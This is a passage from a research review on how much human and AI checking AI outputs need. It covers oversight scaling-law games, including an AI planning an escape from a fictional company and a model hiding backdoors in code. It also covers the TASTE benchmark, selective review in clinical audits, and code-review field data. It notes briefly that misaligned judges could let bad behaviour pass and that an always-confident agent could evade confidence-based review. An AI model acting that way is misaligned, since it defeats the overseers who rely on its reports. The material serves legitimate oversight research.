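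Lijo's reviewer corrected the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed it. Recchia and colleagues' participants also looked up sources, but they often became more confident in a wrong answer. A checker must look in the right place and then recognise the fault there. Lijo's reviewer only had to find the right line, because one line in a company's filing settles whether a figure is right. A non-expert who reads about the law of evidence for twenty minutes may still be unable to settle a legal question, even with well-chosen sources.

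People who work with AI can also trade accuracy for speed. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6 per cent of the time and took about 31 minutes. Those also given an introduction to writing prompts were right 60 per cent of the time and took 26 minutes. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because not much was at stake in an experiment. Lijo notes that the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

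Lijo's experiment used one reviewer model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions. It was also meant to include errors that the drafting model made by itself, but Claude Haiku 5.5 made none in 140 briefs, and a reviewer that checked every line of 20 of them found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing the result cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger Sonnet model do the work alone. With no errors in 140 briefs, the zero-failure bound puts the drafter's error rate below about 2.1 per cent. This is under the 4.5 per cent break-even rate, so a full check of every brief was not worth its cost.

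### Overseeing a stronger system

In Lijo's experiment the reviewer was a stronger model than the drafter. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one model tried to misbehave and the other tried to stop it.

They scored the results with Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, that player's chance of winning is

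1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. Each model had one rating as overseer and another as the overseen system. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their theory is that skill in a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible.

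The table describes the games and gives the overseer's chance of success when the overseen system has a general score 400 points higher.

| Game | What happens | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One hidden enemy tries to eliminate five villagers before they identify it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides a flaw in a program and the other inspects the code | 10.0% |
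| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

These figures allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each extra step makes the gaps smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target system is 500 points stronger than the first overseer, that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the rules favour overseers by 200 points when the two sides are equally able. Overseeing the target directly leaves a 300-point disadvantage and a 15 per cent chance of success. With two steps of 250 points, the disadvantage is only 50 points each time, so each step succeeds 43 per cent of the time and both succeed 18 per cent of the time. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16 per cent. Engels and colleagues found that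 the success rates in their games fell further for stronger systems.

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate is much higher than the other games' rates, but barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing between two answers. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers.

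In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors because they more often wrote hidden flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The games also leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The hidden flaws only had to get past automatic tests and the model inspecting them, and people would often have found them obvious. A real attack might be spread over many files. In the wargame, the AI wrote plans for an escape and another model decided whether they worked, which is weak evidence of whether a system could carry them out. The Mafia games always had five villagers and one enemy.

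The Elo formula has no term for effort either. An overseer with an hour per decision gets the same rating as one with a second, so we cannot tell from the results how much extra checking would make up for a 400-point gap.

### Work with no answer key

A company's filing or a test suite can show that a checker was wrong, but much research can only be judged against other experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

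Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues allowed each researcher about ten minutes per proposal for scoring, discussion and revision, or roughly 90 hours in total.

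To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise the figure. Agreement reached 68 per cent only when researchers judged after discussion and reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements, discarded pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

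The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs at its highest effort setting and 48 per cent at its lowest. The other leading models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none of their scores differed clearly from guessing. Extra computation helped Fable 5 but did not consistently help the others.

Some of the errors were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, well below chance. The models seem to have rewarded proposals that answered the question closely, although the instructions told them not to weigh this heavily. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Changing the order of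 the two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

The comparison with humans has weaknesses. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements but the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a model can use its reasoning time for the same purpose, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought ten minutes per proposal was too little time for people, and that the models had also done too little work to form a considered opinion.

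The 77 per cent estimate is also rough. Often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from two different people. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs of proposals where one such researcher had scored both. Both figures apply only to pairs on which one researcher saw a clear difference. Across all the researchers' judgements, one person's preference barely predicted another's.

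Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank models with similar scores. It is still precise enough to show that general progress had not brought these models close to the researchers' figure.

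A model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. If the ten researchers share the kind of mistaken view that worries Bowkis and colleagues, a model that shares it could score 100 per cent.

### When faults are rare

All these experiments used a far higher proportion of faulty items than a good system would produce. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the answers participants saw were wrong. Checkers may do worse when faults are rarer.

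In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described what is now called the low-prevalence effect. People searching images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one. For AI output, this would mean that the detection rate falls as the system improves. Suppose a system goes from one fault in 10 outputs to one in 100, and reviewers who used to catch 90 per cent of faults now catch 60 per cent. The system produces a tenth as many faults, but the error rate after review falls only by a factor of 2.5, from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

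Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review, that this will happen as AI models become more accurate, because reviewers who rarely find errors will check less. Naito also cites evidence on patent examiners, who have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence concerns time pressure rather than rare faults, but it shows the same link between less effort and weaker checks.

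Checking less when faults are rare can be sensible. Lijo works out how long a reviewer should check to minimise total time, including time lost to missed errors. The model assumes that a missed error wastes 600 minutes, a caught one takes 10 minutes to fix, and an error takes 5 minutes on average to find. Under the best policy, the reviewer misses an error in about 0.85 per cent of drafts, whatever the drafter's error rate. If that rate is already below 0.85 per cent, checking takes more time than it saves.

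| Drafter's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better drafter first makes the work faster and only later makes it more accurate. The reviewer at 2 per cent misses five times as large a share of errors as the one at 10 per cent, and is right to do so at those costs. This becomes dangerous when reviewers cut their effort by more than the costs justify, or when one error is far more serious than the average the model assumes.

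Lijo's experiment could not show whether AI reviewers have the low-prevalence effect, because the sample contained no faulty briefs at a true error rate of 2 per cent and only one at 5 per cent. The reviewer made fewer lookups when it was told that errors were rare, but it was responding to a stated number rather than to long experience of finding no errors.

Planting many faults makes them more common than in ordinary work, so a test may overstate the share a reviewer would normally catch. A realistic test would take much more reviewing time. If a team plants one fault in every 100 outputs and wants to see how reviewers handle 100 faults, the reviewers must read 10,000 outputs. At five minutes each, this takes more than 800 hours, and it would measure the detection rate at only one error rate.

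## Choosing which outputs a human reviews

If people miss more faults when faults are rare, that is one reason to give reviewers outputs that are likely to be wrong. A stronger reason is that random review uses most of the reviewers' time on good outputs, while a team that can guess where the faults are may find most of them in the same number of hours.

### Where the next minute should go

A reviewer's next minute does the most good on the output for which this product is largest:

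chance that the output is faulty × harm the fault would do × chance that the minute catches it.

Suppose an AI agent writes internal summaries and approves refunds. About 5 per cent of the summaries contain a mistake that costs $20 to fix later, and a one-minute check catches half of these mistakes. A minute spent on a summary is therefore worth 0.05 × $20 × 0.5, or 50 cents. Only 0.5 per cent of refunds are wrong, and a one-minute check catches 30 per cent of them, but each wrong refund costs $2,000, so the minute is worth $3. A second minute on the same refund might raise the chance of catching a mistake by only 4 percentage points, which is worth 40 cents. The reviewer should therefore spend one minute on every refund, then one minute on every summary, before giving any refund a second minute.

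If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of fault, human review won't catch it, so the team needs a different check for outputs that may contain it, or a rule against releasing them.

The choice of outputs to review can greatly affect how many faults remain. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and a team can review 1,000. Assume that all faults do equal harm and that reviewers catch and fix every fault they look at. Random review finds about 10 faults and leaves 90, a residual error rate of 0.9 per cent. If the team instead ranks outputs by how suspicious they look, and 80 of the faults fall in the top tenth, reviewing that tenth leaves 20 faults, or 0.2 per cent. To meet a target of 0.1 per cent, the top tenth must contain at least 90 of the faults.

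Making up for a weak ranking takes many extra reviews. If the 20 faults the ranking missed are spread randomly among the other 9,000 outputs, the team would have to review about 4,500 more to find 10 of them. The target is even harder to reach if reviewers miss some faults. If they catch 90 per cent of the faults in the outputs they review, the team can reach 0.1 per cent only if all 100 faults are in the top tenth. If they catch a smaller share, the team can't reach the target with any ranking.

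If outputs are not ranked, reviewers have to check far more of them. Azevedo (2026, *Minimal Oversight*) applies the equivalent of the residual error formula to an agent that is right 55 per cent of the time, with reviewers who catch 65 per cent of its errors. They must check 85 per cent of the outputs to reach a target of 80 per cent correct.

### Models of escalation

Shah and colleagues apply similar reasoning to future AI systems under the heading "resource efficient oversight". The overseer should spend little effort on actions of little consequence, judge the obvious ones quickly, and save careful review for actions that are both consequential and hard to understand. They expect careful human judgement to remain too expensive for every action in training, and even more so in use. A limited amount of it will probably keep average behaviour acceptable but can miss rare failures, so they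 want cheaper AI judges to cover the rest. These judges will be less accurate than careful oversight and usually weaker than the system they watch, and a misaligned judge might deliberately let bad behaviour through. One remedy is to use the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, as the judge.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points that match an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes each escalation as using up part of a limited supply of human attention, which a badly tuned escalation gate can exhaust.

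To get a cost formula, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied a log of 251,734 cases from a multinational company's purchasing process. Each case is a chain of about six events, such as creating an order, recording a delivery and clearing an invoice. They simulated an agent that always takes the step most often taken in the same situation in the past. A person decides instead if the log has fewer than 50 examples of the situation, the sums involved are large, or the next step is too unpredictable. They measured unpredictability in bits, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally likely next steps and 2 bits to four.

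The expected cost of a case is

c_A·T + (c_H − c_A)·E + λ·W,

where T is the average number of decisions in a case, E the number that go to a person, and W the number the agent gets wrong. A decision costs c_A if the agent makes it and c_H if a person does, and each wrong one costs λ. A person should therefore take over when λ times the agent's chance of error is more than c_H − c_A, which is the same kind of break-even rule as in Lijo's experiment.

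Pal and Bhattacharya built the agent from the first 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest, with different limits on unpredictability.

| Unpredictability allowed | Human decisions per case | Cases with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The middle limit requires 0.76 fewer human decisions per case than the strictest one but spoils 6 more cases in 100. The strictest limit is therefore the best of the three if avoiding a spoiled case is worth more than about 13 human decisions, and the loosest is best if it is worth less than about 8.

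Between 1.5 and 2 bits, the agent took over 33 situations. These accounted for only 13.4 per cent of decisions, but 69.1 per cent of cases passed through at least one of them. At 2 bits, 42.3 per cent of cases ran from start to finish without a person, and the agent got every step right in 16.1 per cent.

These results are better evidence about the shape of the trade-off than about real agents. A step counted as wrong if it differed from what the company had done, even if it would have worked equally well, and human decisions always counted as right. A language model that reads the documents might also do much better than an agent that copies the most common step.

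Azevedo's model complicates the allocation rule for very weak agents. In the model, most of the work an agent does under review is on tasks it gets right about 75 per cent of the time. Reviewers find little to correct in tasks the agent nearly always gets right. In tasks it usually gets wrong, most outputs need redoing, so a person might as well do the work from the start. The allocation rule leaves out the effort of fixing errors, so it would send reviewers to the tasks the agent usually gets wrong.

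### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Cheaper checks can also save reviewers time by removing some of the work first. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed set of answers, each of which must pass several automatic verifiers with different prices. The algorithm tries to certify as many answers as possible within the budget while capping the chance of certifying even one that should fail.

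A cheap verifier can show early on that an answer is unlikely to pass, so the algorithm can save expensive verifiers for answers that still look plausible. It also prioritizes answers that it can certify cheaply. Because verifiers are noisy, certifying an answer takes repeated runs, and the number needed grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the distance between the answer's true pass rate and the required one. If the required rate is 50 per cent, an answer that passes 60 per cent of the time takes 16 times as many runs to certify as one that passes 90 per cent of the time. Like VStress-CA, the algorithm leaves many borderline answers undecided.

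Xue and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B. The cheapest verifier checked only that the solution had a readable final answer. The next had the same model solve the question again and compared the two answers. The most expensive did this five times and took the majority answer. With a small budget, spreading the checks evenly certified almost no answers, because there was too little evidence for each one. The algorithm certified more answers than either an even spread or a version that ignored the verifiers' costs, and more of its certified answers were correct.

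Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a certified answer can still be wrong. The guarantee covers only whether an answer would pass the verifiers in the long run. Here the model that wrote the answers also checked them, so it could make the same mistake both times.

### When to review a long task

On a long task, a reviewer has to choose when to look as well as what to look at. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an agent that builds something in stages while a person reviews it a fixed number of times. The agent does not fully know what the person wants, so its error grows with each stage since the last review. A review cuts the error in the stages it covers to a fixed fraction of what it was. Each review takes more work than the one before, because the reviewer reads everything written so far.

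If reading takes almost no effort, reviews work best when evenly spaced. Luo and Ding prove that when reading does take effort, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the task goes on, so most reviews belong near the start. If the effort of reading rises steeply enough, all of them should come at the beginning.

Their scheduling method gives exact answers for simple cases. Suppose a task has ten stages, the person can review three times, and each review halves the error. Let η be the effort of reading one more stage divided by the error each unreviewed stage adds. If η is 0.05, the best times to review are after stages 3, 6 and 9. If η is 0.6, they are after stages 1, 4 and 8. If η is above 6, they are after stages 1, 2 and 3.

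Luo and Ding also tested fixed schedules on two kinds of task. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers and built 10 web pages. Quality was scored out of 10.

| Reviews after stages | Writing quality | Tokens read per paper | Web page quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
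| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Any review was better than none. In the writing task, the differences among the five schedules with reviews were about what chance would produce, so early review mainly saved reading. The web page task gave clearer support for earlier review, since three late reviews cost the most and did worse than both evenly spaced reviews and reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6. In both tasks, AI models acted as reviewer and judge, and the reviewer could compare the work against the real section or the full design brief.

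The theorem depends on the reviewer rereading the whole draft each time. If the reviewer reads only what has changed, the work per review does not rise, which removes the reason to review early. The model also assumes that a mistake is equally harmful at any stage. That may be reasonable for a report, but an agent that spends nine stages preparing a payment and sends it in the tenth needs a review just before the tenth.

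### A test on clinical audits

The fullest test of selective review so far comes from Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a procedure for working out how much human review an agent needs to reach a given reliability. The researchers tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records. One question asks whether an intensive-care patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no or, if data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous, "indeterminate". It also states its confidence as a percentage.

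The review policy is a single cut-off. The system accepts a verdict if the agent's confidence is at or above the cut-off, and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(1 − r)·a + r·h,

where r is the share of cases that go to review, a is the accuracy of the verdicts accepted without review, and h is the reviewers' accuracy.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split 750 cases in half. On the first half, they found the cut-off that needed the least review while beating the target by 5 percentage points, then applied it unchanged to the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval was at or above the target. With the 5-point margin, 95 per cent of the policies they tried passed on the held-out cases, compared with 46 per cent without it.

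On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 per cent. For the models to qualify at a target of 76 per cent, a clinician had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 audits, that is 960 fewer reviews for Sonnet 5.

### Why the two agents needed different amounts of review

Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. When one right verdict and one wrong verdict from the same model are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 68 per cent of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60 per cent for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 per cent. A low confidence cut-off therefore removes more of Sonnet 5's errors. Across the 16 systems, this measure had almost no relation to accuracy. Qwen-3.7-Plus scored highest on it, at 71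 per cent, but had one of the lowest accuracies, at 66.4 per cent.

Being good at ranking is different from being calibrated. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it states 80 per cent confidence. An agent that states 73 per cent on every case and is right on 73 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to review. If another agent states 52 per cent on every right verdict and 51 per cent on every wrong one, it is poorly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two values would find every mistake. Calibration matters when a team uses the number itself, for instance when the allocation rule uses it to estimate the chance of a fault.

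No system's ranking came close to the one in the worked example, which put 80 per cent of the faults in a tenth of the outputs, eight times as many as a random tenth would contain on average. The held-out results imply that Sonnet 5 made 93 errors in 375 cases, and that 50 of them were among the 111 cases below its cut-off. A random 111 cases would have contained about 28 errors, so its ranking did 1.8 times as well as chance.

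The two agents were also less evenly matched than their first-half scores suggest. Without any review, Sonnet 5 was right on 282 of the 375 held-out cases and GPT-5.4 on 260, based on adding up their results for each type of verdict. Some of Sonnet 5's advantage in the final test therefore came from better answers before review.

The table shows how much review six of the systems needed at three targets. "Ranking" measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and "failed" means the policy did not qualify on the held-out cases.

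| System | Accuracy alone | Ranking | Review at 71% target | Review at 76% | Review at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 68% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 65% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 65% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 68% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
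| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 56% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

The amount of review rises in jumps because agents tend to state round numbers, and a cut-off can fall only between the values they use. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could reach 76 per cent only by sending every case to a clinician. These jumps also make it unreliable to compare agents at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better ranking, but needed almost twice as much review at 76 per cent because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target by 11 points.

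### What the test assumed about the reviewers

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time. Because the agents were less accurate than that even on their most confident verdicts, no policy could be more than 90 per cent reliable. The assumption also affects the gap between the two agents in the share of cases that would need review to reach the 76 per cent target.

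| Reviewers' accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

A good ranking helps most when reviewers are mediocre, and the gap between the two policies nearly disappears when reviewers are perfect. Sonnet 5's policy is also safer, because with the cut-off fixed it would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5.4's needs them to be right about 81 per cent.

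The assumed accuracy of 90 per cent may be too high. Clinicians would see the cases the agent was least sure about, which may be harder than average for people too. They might also see the agent's verdict first, and Recchia and colleagues found that people who did so became more confident in wrong answers. Clinicians are experts, unlike Recchia's participants, so they could be much more accurate, but only a trial with real reviewers would show whether they are.

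The benefit of selective review shrinks quickly as the target rises. At 85 per cent, every system needed review of more than 90 per cent of cases. This is partly because the method adds a 5-point margin to the target, which brings it to 90 per cent, the accuracy assumed for the reviewers. Almost the only way to reach that accuracy is to have them review everything. The method also needs many more cases to support strict targets. Even if all 375 held-out cases were correct, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.8 per cent.

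Chatrath and colleagues also tried a simpler policy that always sent "indeterminate" verdicts to a clinician and used the confidence cut-off only for the rest. They expected it to waste reviews, but on average it needed slightly fewer than confidence alone, 48.9 per cent of cases against 53.0 per cent. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for yes and no, so the type of verdict helped predict errors. The researchers expect a policy that fully uses both verdict type and confidence to do better than either alone.

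The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. When success required a sound investigation as well as the right verdict, average review rose from 53.0 to 69.8 per cent of cases. At the 76 per cent target, two Gemini systems went from needing review of about 38 per cent of cases to needing review of every case.

All the cases came from existing records, so the results do not show how the policies would work on new patients or when clinicians have a queue to get through. The researchers who built READY also created the set of clinical questions, and their company has a commercial interest in showing that businesses can use agents safely with limited review. They published both weak and strong results, including the simpler policy's success, so deliberate bias is less of a worry than the narrow range of the test, which covered one kind of work and treated every wrong verdict as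 equally harmful.

### Faults that look safe

Selective review can miss an entire kind of fault, and a larger budget may not fix this. If the ranking rates outputs with that kind of fault as safe, nobody reviews them. In the worked example, 20 faults get through in every batch of 10,000. If they are all of one kind, reviewers never see an example, so the team's records contain only faults that the ranking already rates as risky, and the team cannot use them to correct it.

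A team can guard against this by using some of its reviews on a random sample of the outputs ranked as safe. Suppose it moves 100 of its 1,000 reviews to such a sample from the least suspicious outputs on its review list. If 2 per cent of the outputs it no longer reviews are faulty, the team misses two more faults per batch, and the random sample will usually contain none. The residual error rate rises from 0.20 to about 0.22 per cent. But after ten batches, the team has about a 90 per cent chance of having found at least one faulty output that was ranked as safe.

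Random checks are more valuable when the system changes. Suppose an update to the agent introduces a new fault into 1 per cent of the outputs that the ranking rates as safe. That adds about 90 faults to each batch, nearly doubling the original number. A hundred random checks per batch have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the new faults within three batches, whereas a team that reviews only suspicious outputs may never find one. The team can also use the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, by adding the faults found on the suspicious list to an estimate for everything else. Xue and colleagues take a similar precaution. Their algorithm regularly checks whichever combination of answer and verifier it has tried least, so that it does not rely too much on early results.

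The danger is greatest when the agent's own confidence determines whether its output is reviewed. An agent that always states 100 per cent would never be reviewed under READY's rule, and training could produce such an agent if it rewards outputs that reviewers do not reject. As with the cleaning robot, random inspections ensure that no output is certain to escape review, but they help only if the reviewers can recognise the fault. It also helps if reviewers cannot tell which outputs were chosen at random, since Lijo's AI reviewer checked less when told that errors were rare.

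Reviewed work can also give a misleading picture of the agent that produced it, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers check everything and catch 70 per cent of its errors. The finished work is then 90 per cent right. If the agent's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the finished work is still 85 per cent right, so a 17-point fall in the agent's accuracy shows up as a 5-point fall. A team that relaxes its approval requirements because the finished work looks good may therefore be giving more freedom to an agent that is getting worse. The team should base that decision on the agent's uncorrected outputs, including those in the random sample.

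## Human review in deployed systems

Most field evidence on human review comes from software companies, because they record who reviewed each code change. These records show more about how much people reviewed than about how many faults got through, because ordinary work has no complete list of faults to check against.

### Twice the code

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

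As the load on reviewers doubled, the kind of review that a pull request received changed.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what would happen if each reviewer did a fixed amount of careful review. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer had commented at the same rate, the share of pull requests with a comment would have fallen to 48 per cent of its earlier level, but it fell to 54 per cent.

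A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have made the point. But the company did not get faster at careful review. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 114 hours from first commit to completion. In 2026 that threshold was still about 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall waiting times fell because more changes went through without a human comment.

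### What a revert rate can reveal

Developers can undo a faulty change with a new pull request called a revert. He and colleagues estimate that at the company they studied, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

A steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden large increase in faults that break things quickly and visibly, but it is poor evidence about slower or better hidden faults. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Developers also fix many faults with a new change instead of reverting the original one.

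The revert rate can stay flat while quality falls. Suppose 2 per cent of changes contain a serious fault and the team notices and reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent and the team, now reading less of the code, notices and reverts only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 per cent.

He and colleagues therefore ran a second test of whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon afterwards. After merging an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were simply busier. The difference of about half a point between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The data did not show which files each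 change touched, so a later fix may have had nothing to do with the AI-written code.

### Less review per line elsewhere

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical, but other records also show reduced human review. Bodkin and colleagues examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without visible AI use, and that share hardly changed after early 2024. For pull requests with visible AI use, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

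The 80 per cent figure held steady, but by June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of its early-2024 level for pull requests without visible AI use, and to 36 per cent for those with it. Part of the drop may come from longer code, since a reviewer who takes the same care over a wordier change leaves fewer comments per line. Some of the pull requests without visible AI use probably contain AI-written code that left no trace.

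*On Autopilot?* found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of a project got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote alone.

Many open-source projects have only one or two active members, so part of the high figure in *On Autopilot?* (2026) may come from projects where nobody is available to review.

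Few teams seem to use selective review to direct scarce attention. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 13 per cent of developers used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention, and 25 per cent used it to choose between changes, while 79 per cent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. AI reviewers also make work for people, since 89 per cent of developers checked whether the AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

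### Agents that stop after a few steps

Other businesses limit how many steps an agent can take before a person intervenes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, focusing on 86 systems in regular or pilot use in fields such as banking, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68 per cent had agents that took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47 per cent had agents that took fewer than five.

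Short runs give errors less chance to build up, but an agent that stops every ten steps needs a person to intervene 100 times in a 1,000-step task. The teams could often accept these interruptions because two-thirds of the agents were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and about half served the company's own staff, who could deal with mistakes immediately.

Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74 per cent had people check the outputs and 52 per cent used an AI judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74 per cent shows how common human checking is, not how much each team relies on it. The interviewed teams that used AI judges all combined them with human review. They sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which READY's policy did not do.

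The respondents came mostly from the researchers' professional networks and events, and the study ran from April to November 2025. Some developers have since removed the frequent stops for approval. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would no longer ask most subscribers to approve individual actions. Instead, an automatic check blocks actions that look dangerous and allows the rest.

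### Why better accuracy does not shorten the queue

Naito offers a simple account of why reviewers fall behind. If V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time, they can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

If a team reviews every output, the hours it needs depend on the number of outputs and the time per review, not on the error rate. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and the team reviews 1,000 outputs a week, which takes 167 hours. If the AI system improves from one error in 10 outputs to one in 100, and people respond by using it twice as much, the team needs 333 hours a week.

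L might fall as systems improve, but Naito doubts it would fall much unless reviewers skipped work. Reviewers still have to work out what kind of statement each passage makes, since a factual report and an opinion need different tests. They also have to act on what they accept, and a more accurate system produces more acceptable work to act on.

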